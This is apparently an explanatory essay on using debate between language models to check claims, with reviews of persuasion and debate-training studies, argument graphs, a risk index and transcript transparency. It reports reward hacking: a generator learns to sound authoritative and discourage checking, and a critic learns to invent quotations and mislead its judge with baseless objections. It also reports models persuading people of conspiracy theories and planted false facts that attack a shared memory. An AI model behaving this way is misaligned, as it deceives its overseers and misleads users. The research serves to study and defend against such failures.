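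Only 30% of people correctly identified the manipulated side after giving their verdict. Those who did had chosen that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for everyone else. Spotting the strategy may have protected them, but people may also be more willing to call an argument biased after they have rejected it. Among those who explained their choice, 77% of the people who focused on physical evidence were right, compared with 46% of the others. Liu and colleagues suggest, but did not test, asking judges to assess the evidence, the logic and the replies to counterarguments separately before they decide.

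Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, asked whether true conclusions are easier to argue for. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each talked with a language model about a conspiracy theory they were unsure about. The model was told to argue either for or against the theory. Nearly all the theories were false. The table shows the average change in belief on a scale from 0 to 100.

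| Model | Told to argue for the theory | Told to argue against it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, safeguards removed | +13.6 | −12.1 |
| GPT-4o, standard | +11.9 | −12.9 |
| GPT-4o, told to use only accurate arguments | +4.6 | −11.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 |
| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | −14.0 | not stated separately |

Truth had no consistent advantage unless the model kept to it, whether by instruction or by default. Instructing GPT-4o to be accurate cut its power to promote a theory by about two-thirds and barely affected its power to argue against one. The drop was partly because the model refused to promote the theory, or ended up arguing against it, in 14.8% of conversations. Even without that instruction, GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theory when told to support it.

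Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, GPT-4o raised belief in the theory, by 5.1 points when it was instructed to be accurate and by about 11 when it was not. A model can mislead by leaving out context or by placing two true statements side by side. Checking each claim separately would miss this, so the debate also needs to challenge the conclusion that the claims are supposed to support.

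The conversations resembled consultancy, since nobody argued the other side. When a second conversation corrected the false claims in the first experiment, belief dropped by 19.2 points, to below where it had started. An opponent may therefore undo much of the effect of false claims. But the participants also learned that the first model had misled them, which a judge in an ordinary debate would not know. Costello and colleagues also found that people rated the model's arguments as stronger when it promoted a theory than when it argued against one, so a judge's impression of argument quality is a poor guide to accuracy.

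### When models train against the judge

Debaters that aren't trained on the judge's verdicts will exploit its weaknesses only by accident or on instruction, but training rewards them for exploiting those weaknesses. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a Google DeepMind study from August 2026, tested whether an opponent keeps a weak judge reliable during such training. In RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, one model's verdicts serve as another's reward, and reward hacking means earning a high reward without doing the task well.

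One model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, learned both to solve mathematics problems as the generator and to argue as the critic that its solutions were wrong. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, gave eight verdicts on each exchange. If six of the eight favoured the generator, the generator received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

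Without a critic, the judge's approval kept rising while the share of correct solutions peaked and then fell. The generator had learned to sound authoritative and discourage close checking, and the judge's assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. When training included a critic, accuracy levelled off near its peak and the judge's verdicts stayed reliable for much longer. This is valuable because someone without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

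The peak was only slightly higher with a critic (74.7%) than without one (72.6%). Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so debate recovered 2.1 of the 4.7 points between training without a critic and training on the correct answers, or about 45% of the gap.

The team then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. A critic still helped, and adding a rebuttal from the generator raised accuracy further, almost to that of the normal judge with a critic alone. The team had found no benefit from the rebuttal with the normal judge in early experiments.

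In early experiments with no limit on length, the critic's criticisms grew longer and it won almost every debate, because the judge tended to favor whichever side wrote more. The critic also speaks second, so it can adapt its attack to the solution, while the generator has to write a solution that will withstand any attack. The researchers therefore limited criticisms to between 50 and 150 words, which kept training stable. However, a short criticism may not be able to explain a subtle error.

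The critic's rewards also overrode its instructions. In one version, the prompt told the critic to confirm correct solutions and object only to real flaws. It often followed this instruction early in training but rarely did by the end, because it received a higher reward when the judge rejected the solution. Against the weakened judge, the critic sometimes invented quotations. A program that compares quotations with the solution, like the one Khan and colleagues used, could have caught those.

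Another experiment shows that a critic can detect a wrong claim and still lose the debate. When the critic was trained on correct answers to classify solutions as right or wrong, it learned to do so accurately. When it was rewarded for persuading the judge of the correct verdict, it improved only slowly. The team thinks the judge's verdicts may have been too hard to change or too inconsistent for the critic to learn from.

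Wells and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment with a less favourable result. Their generator's accuracy rose, but the critic learned to mislead the judge with baseless criticisms, and reward hacking got worse over training. The DeepMind researchers point out that Wells and colleagues used easier problems, most of which their model could solve from the start, and limited the model's reasoning to compensate. The studies also differed in their models and training methods, so it isn't clear which difference mattered. In both studies, the critic learned to manipulate the judge when it could.

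Misleading criticisms matter less in training than in checking claims. In their summary of *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the researchers explain that they keep only the generator's first answer after training. They compare the critic to a highly motivated defence lawyer. The critic may argue a weak case as long as the pressure improves the generator's answers. When a critic is used to check a text, its objections determine which claims a reader sees, so a critic that has learned to win even by misleading would be a poor choice.

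### Matching the decider to the dispute

A debate can use different deciders for different disputes:

| Question in dispute | Suitable decider | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Does the source contain these words or this figure? | A program that searches the source | The words may not support the claim |
| Does the code or calculation work? | Running it | The test may not cover the case that fails |
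| Does the source support the claim as worded? | A person or model that reads the source as well as the debate | Length or style may sway the judge |
| Which of two conflicting sources is right? | Several different judges who vote before any discussion | They may share an assumption |

People are too slow to judge every disputed claim. Each session in the COVID-19 study took about 11 minutes, so 20 claims would take one person nearly four hours. It would take less of people's time to have a program settle the claims it can, have models judge the rest, and have people judge only the claims on which the models disagree or change their verdict when the speaking order changes.

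Suppose the first model in the solar panel example defends its figure with a register of grid connections, and the second objects that a block of flats may have one connection for many households. A program can confirm the number of connections, but a judge has to read how the register defines a connection to decide whether that number can stand in for the number of households. If the register doesn't define it, the judge should be able to leave the claim unresolved.

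## What it means for a claim to survive challenge

If a judge can't tell whether a grid connection stands for one household or many, the solar panel claim neither stands nor falls. A ledger therefore needs more than two outcomes. A claim can finish a debate with any of six statuses:

| Final status | Condition |
|---|---|
| Defended with evidence | An opponent gave a specific reason against the claim, the defender answered that reason with evidence, and the opponent accepted the answer or the judge ruled for it. |
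| Narrowed | The defender replaced the claim with a weaker one that the challenge doesn't affect. |
| Withdrawn | The defender gave up the claim, or the judge struck it out, and nothing replaced it. |
| Deadlocked | Each side answered the other, and neither the debaters nor the judge could settle the dispute. |
| Challenged but never answered | The debate ended before the defender replied to a specific challenge. |
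| Never challenged | Nobody gave a specific reason against the claim. |

Only a claim defended with evidence has survived. A narrowed claim is a new claim, and its own status starts at "never challenged".

An unchallenged claim that remains in the text at the end of a debate has not necessarily survived challenge, because critics can be silent for different reasons. A critic may have compared the claim with its source and found nothing wrong. It may also have spent its turns on other claims, shared the author's misreading, or never received the claim, as happens to many causal claims in CLAIR-Fin. The transcript looks the same in all these cases unless the critic has to report which claims it examined. A reader can then treat "examined, no objection" as some evidence of support. If there is no such report, the absence of a challenge is not evidence that the claim is supported.

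### Attacks and replies as a graph

After several rounds of challenge and reply, it can be hard to tell whether the original claim stands. *On the acceptability of arguments and its fundamental role in nonmonotonic reasoning* (Dung, 1995) gives the standard method for deciding. An argumentation framework is a pair (*AR*, *attacks*), where *AR* is a set of arguments and *attacks* specifies which argument attacks which. An argument is acceptable with respect to a set *S* if each of its attackers is attacked by some member of *S*. A cautious reader should accept the arguments found by starting with the empty set, adding every argument that is acceptable with respect to the set so far, and repeating until nothing changes. Dung calls the resulting set the grounded extension.

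Later work expresses the same idea with labels. *A Logical Account of Formal Argumentation* traces this approach to Pollock and to Jakobovits and Vermeir. Caminada (2008), in *A Gentle Introduction to Argumentation Semantics*, states the rules:

- An argument is *in* if all its attackers are out.
- It is *out* if at least one attacker is in.
- Otherwise it is *undecided*.

Let A be the argument, based on the town's survey, that 34% of households have solar panels. B is the objection that the survey counts only building permits, and C is the reply that an appendix to the survey gives the share of households. Nothing attacks C, so C is in. C attacks B and is in, so B is out. A's only attacker, B, is out, so A is in.

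Now suppose someone raises objection D, that the survey's publisher has withdrawn the appendix, and nobody answers it. D is in, which puts C out, B in and A out, the reverse of their earlier labels.

Finally, suppose the first model adds to C the claim that the publisher withdrew a different appendix, and neither side can show which one it was. C and D now attack each other.

| Attacks | A | B | C | D |
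|---|---|---|---|---|
| B on A, C on B | in | out | in | – |
| The same, and D on C | out | in | out | in |
| The same, and C on D | undecided | undecided | undecided | undecided |

The rules allow three labellings in the last case. The first has C and A in, the second has D in and A out, and the third leaves all four arguments undecided. The third is the cautious choice and matches the grounded extension. Caminada's example of a mutual attack is a pair of arguments, one that Nixon was a pacifist because he was a Quaker and the other that he was not because he was a Republican. A deadlocked claim in a debate has the same structure.

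These rules favour whoever speaks last. Dung presents the theory as an account of the saying "The one who has the last word laughs best". An argument with no attackers is always labelled "in", so an objection made on the final turn defeats its target even if the defender had no turn left to answer it. Claims that nobody attacked also get the same label as claims that opponents attacked and failed to defeat. The labels alone therefore can't replace the six statuses.

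The larger omission is the quality of an attack. Dung treats an argument as an abstract object and ignores its internal structure, so a foolish objection counts as much as a decisive one. If B had misread the survey and nobody had noticed, A would still be rejected. The graph also doesn't represent how strong an argument is or whether claims depend on one another.

Someone therefore has to check the attacks before computing the labels. *TRACE* (Chang and Chang, 2026), which proposes a format for recording a system's reasoning, includes this step in a worked example. The claim is that schools should fund music programs to raise math scores, because students who take music lessons score higher. Three arguments attack it: family income may explain both the lessons and the scores, stronger students may be more likely to take up music, and experiments have generally failed to find the effect.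 A reply to the first objection is that some studies control for income. The audit finds that those controls are only partial, so the reply doesn't count as defeating the objection, and the claim is labeled *out*.

The audit did not affect the final label in this case, because even a successful reply about income would have left the other two objections unanswered, and either is enough to defeat the claim. If income had been the only objection, the outcome would have depended entirely on the audit.

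### Commitments and concessions

A debater can also change which claims it stands by, and an attack graph doesn't show this. Logicians who study dialogue track these changes with a commitment store, a list of the statements each participant has taken on. Walton (1993), in *Commitment, Types of Dialogue, and Fallacies*, takes the idea from C. L. Hamblin, who described it in 1970. A commitment is what someone has publicly said and accepted, not a state of mind. The idea suits language models well because a reader can check what a model wrote without deciding whether it believes anything.

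Krabbe (1999), in *The Problem of Retraction in Critical Discussion*, summarizes and extends the account of commitment that he and Walton published in 1995. He distinguishes assertions, which a speaker must defend if asked, from concessions, which a speaker only lets the other side use in an argument and need not support with evidence.

Suppose a critic writes, "Even if the survey is accurate, it counts permits." The critic has conceded the survey's accuracy for the sake of argument, and nobody has checked it. A program that lists every point the debaters agree on could wrongly record the survey as verified.

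Retracting a reason affects other statements. In one of Krabbe's examples, Peter says the fine skating weather will hold because John says the almanac says so. Olga asks what good the almanac is, and Peter gives it up and points to weather reports instead. By Krabbe's rule, Peter has now dropped the whole argument from the almanac, including the assumption that John is reliable, so Olga has no reason to keep questioning that assumption. But Peter is still committed to his claim about the weather. Similarly, a model that gives up a citation still has to find other support for its claim or retract the claim too.

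Krabbe also describes how Hamblin's system deals with contradictions. If a participant is committed to both a statement and its negation, the other can demand a resolution, and the participant must drop one. This move could help expose internal contradictions, which a debate that takes claims one at a time tends to miss.

Some commitments are hidden. For example, a model that turns 900 grid connections into 900 households relies on the assumption that each connection serves one household. Walton's remedy is to ask the other party directly whether it is committed to the assumption. If the answer is yes, the assumption becomes an assertion that the critic can challenge.

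Claim checking needs a stricter rule for retractions than Krabbe's. He thinks that someone who retracts an assertion needn't explain why, since they are giving in to the opponent. But language models sometimes withdraw correct claims under pressure, so without a stated reason, the reader can't tell whether a withdrawal corrected an error. The ledger should record the challenge that led to the withdrawal and the evidence behind it.

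### A worked audit

In this invented example, Model 1 has written a summary of solar power in the coastal town, containing six claims:

1. The 2024 energy survey records 240 permits for solar panels.
2. Permits rose from 200 to 240 because of a new subsidy.
3. 34% of households have panels.
4. 900 households have panels.
5. Panels supply a tenth of the town's electricity.
6. About two-thirds of households have no panels.

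Models 2 and 3 come from other developers. All three models have access to the survey, the grid operator's register and the county's annual report. They take turns in order for two rounds, and a judge then rules on whatever remains in dispute.

In the first round, Model 1 presents the summary. Model 2 objects to the first three claims. It points out that the survey gives a figure of 200 permits in its introduction, reports a subsidy and a rise in permits without connecting them, and contains no figure for households. Model 3 objects to claim 4, because the register lists 900 connections with panels and a block of flats may share one connection.

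In the second round, Model 1 quotes the survey's permit table, which gives 200 for 2023 and 240 for 2024. It narrows claim 2 to "Permits rose from 200 to 240 in the year after the subsidy began" and withdraws claim 3. It defends claim 4 by asserting that each connection in the register is one household. Model 2 checks the permit table, accepts claim 1 and finds no fault with the narrowed claim. Model 3 rejects the defence of claim 4 and raises a new objection, that the county report's figure of a tenth covers the whole county and not the town. The debate ends there. The judge finds no definition of "connection" in the register and leaves claim 4 unresolved.

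An auditor can now fill in the ledger, using the attacks and replies in the transcript to assign the labels. The narrowed claim gets its own row, 2a.

| Claim | Challenge | Reply | Label | Final status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. 240 permits | The introduction gives 200 | The permit table gives 200 for 2023 and 240 for 2024 | in | Defended with evidence |
| 2. Subsidy caused the rise | The survey states no cause | Model 1 replaced the claim with 2a | out | Narrowed |
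| 2a. Permits rose after the subsidy began | None | – | in | Never challenged (Model 2 checked it against the survey) |
| 3. 34% of households | The survey has no such figure | Model 1 agreed | out | Withdrawn |
| 4. 900 households | Flats may share a connection | Each connection is one household, without evidence | undecided | Deadlocked |
| 5. A tenth of electricity | The figure is for the county | None, because the debate ended | out | Challenged but never answered |
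| 6. Two-thirds have no panels | None | – | in | Never challenged (its support was claim 3) |

Claim 6 is the most serious problem in the summary. Model 1 got "about two-thirds" by subtracting 34% from 100%, but it has since withdrawn the 34%. Nobody attacked claim 6, so it counts as accepted in the graph, with the same status as claim 1. In the commitment store, Model 1 lost its argument for claim 6 when it withdrew claim 3, but it is still committed to claim 6 and must now support it in another way or withdraw it.

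The label for claim 5 is also unreliable. Model 3's objection is labeled "in" only because nobody answered it. If the county report has a separate table for the town that also gives a tenth, the objection is wrong and the claim has support. The auditor should check the report before deleting anything.

Only claim 1 has survived a challenge. Five of the six claims remain in the summary in some form, so counting the remaining claims would misleadingly make the summary look largely sound.

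### How much survival raises the probability of support

Bayes' rule gives the weight of this evidence. Let *p* be the share of claims that have support before the debate, *s* the share of supported claims that survive, and *c* the catch rate. If an opponent challenges every claim, the probability that a surviving claim has support is

*ps* / [*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)].

Suppose that 80% of claims have support and that 95% of those survive debate. If the debate catches 60% of unsupported claims, the probability that a surviving claim has support is 0.76 / (0.76 + 0.08), or about 90%. If it catches 20%, the probability is 0.76 / (0.76 + 0.16), or about 83%, which is only slightly higher than the 80% before the debate.

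| Catch rate | Probability of support if the claim survives | Probability of support if the claim falls |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 80% | 80% |
| 20% | 83% | 50% |
| 60% | 90% | 25% |
| 90% | 97% | 18% |

If a debate catches 5% of unsupported claims and defeats supported claims at the same rate, its verdicts carry no information. At a catch rate of 20%, half of the claims it defeats are supported. A reader can't judge a claim's survival or defeat without an estimate of the catch rate, which has to come from tests on claims already known to be supported or unsupported.

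Surviving several challenges is stronger evidence, provided the challenges are independent. Surviving a second challenge that merely repeats the first adds almost no evidence. With a catch rate of 60%, each survival multiplies the odds of support by 0.95/0.40, or about 2.4, so two survivals raise the probability from 80% to about 96%. With a catch rate of 20%, the factor is only 0.95/0.80, or about 1.2. It then takes ten survivals to pass 95%, and by that point about 40% of the supported claims would have failed at least one challenge.

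The formula assumes that every claim is challenged. When a critic chooses its targets, being chosen is evidence that a claim lacks support. In the earlier example, 50 of the text's 1,000 claims lacked support, and the critic challenged 40 of those and 95 supported claims. Before anyone replies, a challenged claim therefore has only a 70% chance (95/135) of being supported. If the judge rules correctly on 80% of supported and unsupported claims alike, 76 supported and 8 unsupported claims survive, so about 90% of the survivors have support. Of the 865 claims the critic didn't challenge, 855 have support, or about 99%.

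An unchallenged claim can thus be more reliable than one that survived a challenge, but only if a capable critic has read it. If the critic never read it, the probability stays at the initial 95%. The evidence also differs, because a reader can inspect the exchange over a defended claim and judge the reply, but must rely on the critic's general record to trust an unchallenged one.

### A risk index that treats challenge as danger

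CLAIR-Fin gives every claim that passes its final audit a "Hallucination Risk Index" between 0 and 1, where higher means riskier. Faria and colleagues say that it distinguishes claims that survived real scrutiny from claims that nobody contested. The formula is

*HRI* = 0.40(1 − *γ*) + 0.25(1 − *s*) + 0.20*r* + 0.15 min(*h*/3, 1).

Here *γ* is the auditing model's confidence that the evidence entails the claim. The strength of the evidence, *s*, is now the weight of the winning kind of evidence multiplied by the system's confidence in it. The third term adds 0.20 if the first draft needed a repair (*r* = 1), and the last term depends on *h*, the number of high-severity faults the opponent found. Faria and colleagues chose the four weights by hand.

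Suppose two numerical claims each have a table cell as their best evidence. The system's confidence in each cell is 0.8 and the weight for tables is 0.55, so *s* is 0.44. In both cases *γ* is 0.9.

The first claim also has a calculated figure, so it skips the debate. It has no repairs and no faults, and its index is

0.04 + 0.14 + 0 + 0 = 0.18.

The second has prose and a chart instead of the calculated figure, so it goes to debate. The system repairs its draft once, the opponent finds three serious faults, and the revised claim passes the audit. Its index is

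0.04 + 0.14 + 0.20 + 0.15 = 0.53.

The claim that no opponent examined therefore looks much safer than the one that survived a debate. When *γ* and *s* are equal, an unexamined claim can never score as riskier than a debated one, because the last two terms can only add risk and no term lowers it for a successful defence. The index also can't distinguish a claim that was never debated from one that an opponent examined and found free of serious faults, since both score zero on the last two terms.

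It is reasonable to treat faults as a warning about claims that a critic has read. As the 1,000-claim example showed, a critic's objections tend to fall on weaker claims, and a repaired draft may still have problems. This reasoning doesn't apply to claims that the critic never saw, but CLAIR-Fin gives them the same zero.

The evidence term creates another oddity by setting a minimum risk score for each claim type. Even with perfect confidence, *s* can't exceed the largest weight for the claim's type, so a numerical claim never scores below 0.11. A causal claim can score as low as 0.06 because prose has a weight of 0.75 for causes. Causal claims can therefore get the lowest risk scores, even though they are among the least likely to face the opponent.

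Faria and colleagues tested the index by correlating it with whether answers were correct, and found a correlation of −0.072. The correlation should be negative, since higher risk should go with fewer correct answers, but the index accounts for only about 0.5% of the variation in correctness. With 500 questions, a correlation at least this far from zero would arise by chance about one time in ten.

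The index covers only claims that passed the audit, and excluding the worst claims may weaken the correlation. Faria and colleagues interpret the result as a small but real addition to the audit's pass-or-fail verdict. They also cite two banking experts who rated the system's decisions to decline a question at 4.06 and 3.95 out of 5. Those ratings don't support the index, because under the published rules the system declines only when no claim passes the audit, regardless of the index.

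CLAIR-Fin's other labels don't show whether a claim survived challenge either. A claim that passes is labeled "Supported" or "StronglySupported" depending on *s* alone. There is no label for deadlock. If serious faults remain after two revisions, the claim still goes to the audit, and the system resolves it at whatever confidence it has reached. CLAIR-Fin saves the opponent's findings, so a reader could reconstruct each claim's status from them, but not from the index, which reduces them to a number.

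### Why the ledger matters more than the consensus

Chang and Chang argue that the debaters' agreement shouldn't carry much weight, partly because of older results about how people reach agreement. Participants who repeatedly average their opinions will converge whether or not the shared opinion is true. Rational agents who start from the same beliefs can't knowingly go on disagreeing, so their eventual agreement is no surprise. Panels of language models learn from overlapping data and start with similar views. For such panels, Chang and Chang write, "the object that carries evidential weight is not the consensus but the ledger". By the ledger they mean the evidence that came out during the exchange and passed an audit, together with a history of how each position changed in response.

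They suggest three tests that follow from this view. A judge who sees the ledger but not the transcript should be able to reach the same verdict. The verdict should also stay the same when the debaters swap roles. It should change when the decisive evidence is removed, so claim 1 in the solar panel ledger should lose its status if the row of the permit table is deleted. If a judge still accepted the claim, the quotation would not have been the real reason for the verdict.

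Each TRACE (Typed Reasoning And Commitment Evidence) record contains the type of claim, the evidence and unstated assumptions behind it, the objections, and a verdict of accepted, accepted with qualification, revised, deferred or rejected. To defer a claim, the system must name the evidence that would settle it. In the music example, the system provisionally accepts that music students score higher. It defers the claim that lessons raise scores, naming a study that assigns lessons at random as the evidence needed. It rejects the recommendation to fund music programs to raise scores.

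The type of claim limits what a debate can establish. Chang and Chang state as a proposition that if all the evidence is observational, such as a correlation between lessons and scores, no debate can justify a causal conclusion stronger than the data and the stated assumptions allow. Adding models or rounds doesn't change this, although a debater may bring in an experiment or point out an assumption that the others are willing to grant. A causal claim that survives ten rounds over the same correlation is no better supported than it was after the first round.

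A record's verdict also doesn't determine what its user should do. Working from the same entry, the writer of a local newsletter might print the deadlocked figure of 900 households with a note about flats, while an engineer planning the town's grid might refuse to use it. Users' obligations include adding their decision to the record and never treating an incomplete or unreadable record as acceptance.

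The paper offers a schema and no performance results. It specifies an experiment, left to future work, that would compare two agents identical except that one must pass its records through the system before saving anything to memory. The argument that consensus is weak evidence doesn't depend on that experiment and is supported by the studies of correlated errors. It is unknown whether TRACE records lead to better decisions. Language models would fill in many of the fields, and a model that misreads a survey can enter its mistake in a neatly organized record. Chang and Chang accept this risk and reply that people can at least inspect an error in a named field. That is true of the permit table, which anyone can look up, but less true of an "unstated assumption" that a model has reconstructed.

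### Showing a disagreement instead of resolving it

If the ledger is what counts, a system that settles conflicts before anyone sees them destroys evidence. Khan, Khalid and colleagues (2026), a different group from the one that ran the debates over hidden stories, measured the harm this does in a debate in *Surfacing Disagreement Beats Resolving It*. Three debaters answered questions about long conversations using a shared memory, which stored each fact as a subject, a relation and an object. When two stored facts conflicted, one version of the system passed on only the highest-ranked one. The other passed on all the conflicting facts in ranked order, with who had written each one and whether a later entry had replaced it.

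The researchers planted a false fact for each of 122 questions. Each came from a writer outside the debate, contradicted the true fact and was dated 30 days after it, so any rule that chose the newest entry would choose the false one.

| | Only the top-ranked fact | All conflicting facts |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with the correct answer (F1, from 0 to 1) | 0.116 | 0.456 |
| Successful attacks, out of 122 | 22 | 7 |
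| Tokens per question | 11,318 | 11,550 |

Showing the debaters the conflict greatly improved the answers and cost about 2% more. Both differences are far larger than chance would explain. The debaters could weigh the two facts against the rest of the evidence, which the ranking rule could not do.

In the first measurement, the gain on the questions with planted facts was much smaller, at 0.084. The memory processed at most 40 facts per question in that run, which left out about three-quarters of the planted contradictions. Raising the limit to 200 gave the figures in the table.

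The system could also screen new facts for plausibility before storing them, partly by checking whether the people and things they mentioned were already in memory. The planted facts always passed that check because the researchers had built them from familiar names, but only 53% of the correct answers passed. With the higher limit, turning the screening on lowered F1 by 0.075. A claim that fits what a system has already stored may therefore pass such a test without any support.

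All the results come from one model, gpt-oss-120b. On a second collection, made up of Wikipedia paragraphs, showing debaters the conflict raised F1 by 0.111 on questions where a conflict reached them, but the gain over all questions could be due to chance. Debaters given the entire conversation scored higher than those given any version of the memory, but used about 13 times as many tokens.

The study examined what debaters receive and did not test whether human readers would ignore a list of conflicting facts or find it confusing. Still, the study gives some reason to print the deadlocked claim in the solar panel summary with both readings of the register, "900 connections, which may or may not be 900 households", and to let readers decide, since they may know how the town's flats are wired.

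## What a published transcript must contain to be checked

A reader who knows how the town's flats are wired can improve the ledger's entry about grid connections, but only if the record includes the register and the models' exact words about it. The record must also let a reader who knows nothing about the town confirm that the debate took place as described and that the organizer didn't pick the one run that came out well.

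Claim 1 in the solar panel ledger is that the survey records 240 permits. To check the claim's status, an outsider finds Model 2's objection and Model 1's reply in the transcript, then looks for 240 in the survey's permit table. This takes a few minutes if the organizer has published the transcript and the survey. If only the ledger is public, the outsider has to take the objection, the reply and the outcome on trust.

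### Ten things to publish

| What to publish | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|
| Exact model versions, settings and dates | A provider updates a model under the same name, and a later test seems to contradict the debate. |
| All prompts | A model follows an instruction to resist or agree, and readers take this for its assessment of the evidence. |
| Raw outputs | A program or an editor drops some words, and nobody can restore them. |
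| Retrieved sources, as the debaters received them | A web page changes, and a genuine quotation looks invented. |
| Turn order | An objection looks unanswerable when the defender had no turn left. |
| Parsing failures | A program records a vote that no model cast. |
| The judge's rulings, with reasons | A deadlock becomes a win in the summary. |
| Discarded runs | The organizer repeats the debate until the claim survives. |
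| Human edits and interventions | A person's hint looks like a model's discovery. |
| File hashes | Someone changes the transcript after publication. |

A hash is a short string that a program calculates from a file, and in practice any change to the file produces a different string. If the organizer publishes the transcript's hash on the day of the debate, anyone can later confirm that the transcript hasn't changed. The hash doesn't show that the transcript was genuine to begin with, since someone could invent one and then hash it. When copyright or privacy rules out publishing a source, the organizer can publish the quoted passages and a hash of the whole document, and anyone who has a copy can check that it matches.

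Discarded runs are easy to leave out of a published transcript, and omitting them can badly mislead readers. Suppose a debate catches a certain unsupported claim 60% of the time, and the organizer runs it five times and publishes only the run most favorable to the claim. If the runs are independent, the claim survives at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92%. The published transcript could be accurate and complete except that it omits the other four runs.

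### A large effect that nobody can explain

Because of parsing failures, nobody can interpret the largest effect of debate in a July 2026 audit of model judges. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) studied how far a score depends on the model that gives it. In one of their tests, LLMBar, the judge has to pick the better answer in each of 419 pairs. In one experiment, two judges debated their verdicts for up to three rounds.

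When the small model Qwen3-1.7B debated a much stronger one, GLM-5.1, accuracy rose by 31.7 percentage points between the first verdict and the last. With two other strong partners, it rose by 30.5 and 28.9 points. Pairs from the same family and pairs of strong models gained only 0.5 to 5.0 points. For comparison, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy was 46.3% with a single vote and 48.2% with a majority of five votes.

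The program saved the verdicts from each round, but it didn't save the models' responses or record whether it had found a readable verdict in them. When it found none, it recorded a vote for answer A in the first round and kept the previous verdict in later rounds.

Either rule can produce a misleading result. Suppose a judge picks the better answer in 80 cases out of 100, but the program can't read 40 of its first responses. If A is the right answer half the time, the first-round score is

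60 × 0.8 + 40 × 0.5 = 68.

If the program can read every response in the last round, the score rises to 80, even though the judge's verdicts are the same. Under the second rule, a model that produces only responses the program can't read after the first round appears to have kept its original answer despite every argument against it.

Even if parsing failures were rare, the gain might have little to do with argument. Qwen3-4B and GLM-5.1 reached 89.7% after debate, and GLM-5.1 alone scored 90.0%. The weaker judge may have just adopted the stronger one's verdicts, in which case asking the stronger judge alone would have worked as well. Yang and colleagues therefore call the result suggestive and don't treat it as evidence that deliberation helps. The raw responses would have shown how often parsing failed and whether the weaker judge gave reasons for changing its verdict. A new experiment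 could record such responses but couldn't recover those from the original debates.

Yang and colleagues recommend that anyone who reports a debate among judges publish the raw outputs, the verdict from each round, the share of readable verdicts and the rule for handling unreadable ones. They also recommend testing each pair of answers in both orders. MiniMax-M2.7, one of their better judges, changed 14.7% of its verdicts when the order of the two answers was swapped, and Qwen3-1.7B changed 32.0%.

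### Three public records

Opper, a company that provides access to many AI models through one interface, runs a website where anyone can put a question to a panel of them. Wunderlich explains the procedure in *About the AI Roundtable*. Each model first picks one of the listed options and gives its reasons, without knowing that other models are taking part. If the models disagree, each then sees the others' names, votes and reasons and can change its vote. Another model writes a summary.

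Architecture of Quiet is an archive of long conversations among Claude, Gemini and GPT with a human facilitator, Matt Lovett. Its sessions from March 2026, some under the name AI Council, are mostly reflective conversations rather than debates over claims. They are still useful examples because their publisher set out to document them fully.

The table compares Opper's debate *How accurate are these round table discussions?* with two of these sessions, Architecture of Quiet's *Stateless* (2026) and *What do you do there?* (2026).

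| | Opper debate | *Stateless* | *What do you do there?* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | Product names | Version names | Version names |
| Prompts | The question and the options | A summary of the opening briefing | The full instructions |
| Outputs | One statement per model, from a two-round debate | 16 rounds, with two turns printed twice | 18 rounds, with the time of each turn |
| Result | "Majority", for a 3–3 tie | No ruling | No ruling |

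In the Opper debate, six models estimated how accurate such discussions are. Three chose 41–60% and three chose 61–80%. The heading reports a majority for the lower range, but the summary calls the result a perfect deadlock. Opper's *AI Roundtable stats* (2026) defines a majority as more than half, so three of six votes doesn't qualify. Readers can spot the mistake because the record includes the votes, but they can't tell how Opper counted this debate when it reported agreement in 65% of 31,960 completed sessions.

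The same debate shows how a missing round can hide whether a claim had support. Grok 4.1 Fast said that AI debates are 50–70% accurate on benchmarks. Claude Opus 4.6 praised the point, and Kimi K2.5 accepted the figure despite arguing for the other side. Sonar Pro objected that its search results contained no such evidence, but the debate ended there. Grok referred to studies it had already cited, presumably in the first round, but the record contains only the second-round statements, so readers can't tell whether the figure had a source. Sonar Pro's statement has numbered citations but no list of sources.

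*Stateless* promises that nobody altered the models' output, but Claude's and Gemini's turns in round 15 repeat their round 14 turns word for word. The models might have repeated themselves, but a copying error is much more likely, and timestamped raw outputs would show which happened. According to the facilitator's notes, the session was also cut short in round 11, but the transcript continues to round 16. The opening briefing gave the models a timeline of recent events and asked them to assess their earlier predictions. Because the transcript only summarizes this briefing, a reader can't always tell which facts came from it and which the models added.

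A third session, Architecture of Quiet's *The Weather We Made* (2026), lists the full transcript of an earlier session among the materials given to the models. According to the documentation further down, they received it after round 14 of 19, so it could have influenced only the last five rounds, though a reader of the list would assume that they had it from the start. The archive reconstructed these details afterwards, according to the same documentation, and took the date from a PDF file. Architecture of Quiet had earlier published the same session under a different header. Without hashes or a version history, someone who cites the session can't be sure that readers will see the same page.

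In both versions, some of Gemini's turns begin mid-sentence; one starts with "captures that lack". The missing first word is probably "Claude", which a program may have removed because it mistook the name for a speaker label. If so, the promise of unaltered output is wrong even though no person edited anything.

*What do you do there?* is easier to check because it includes the instructions given to the models. The first instructions called for an "adversarial, truth-seeking debate" in which each model takes a position and attacks the others' arguments. A second message asked for natural and sincere responses. A reader could not have guessed the first instructions from the conversation that followed, which was mostly introspective. The transcript also includes the facilitator's turns, so readers can see that Claude and Gemini began to list their own habits of hedging in response to his criticism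 of GPT-5.2 for hedging.

The archive discloses some of these weaknesses, including that its first four sessions are being documented retroactively, and it has a section for failed or abandoned sessions.

### When only the final text remains

Sometimes there is no transcript to check. Someone copies a few paragraphs from a debate into a report, and the names and turns disappear. Nian, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When Only the Final Text Survives*, propose a way to recover which model wrote which part. Their method, published in March 2026, hides a statistical signature in each model's choice of words:

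1. Each model has a secret key, which defines a pattern of small increases and decreases in the probabilities of words.
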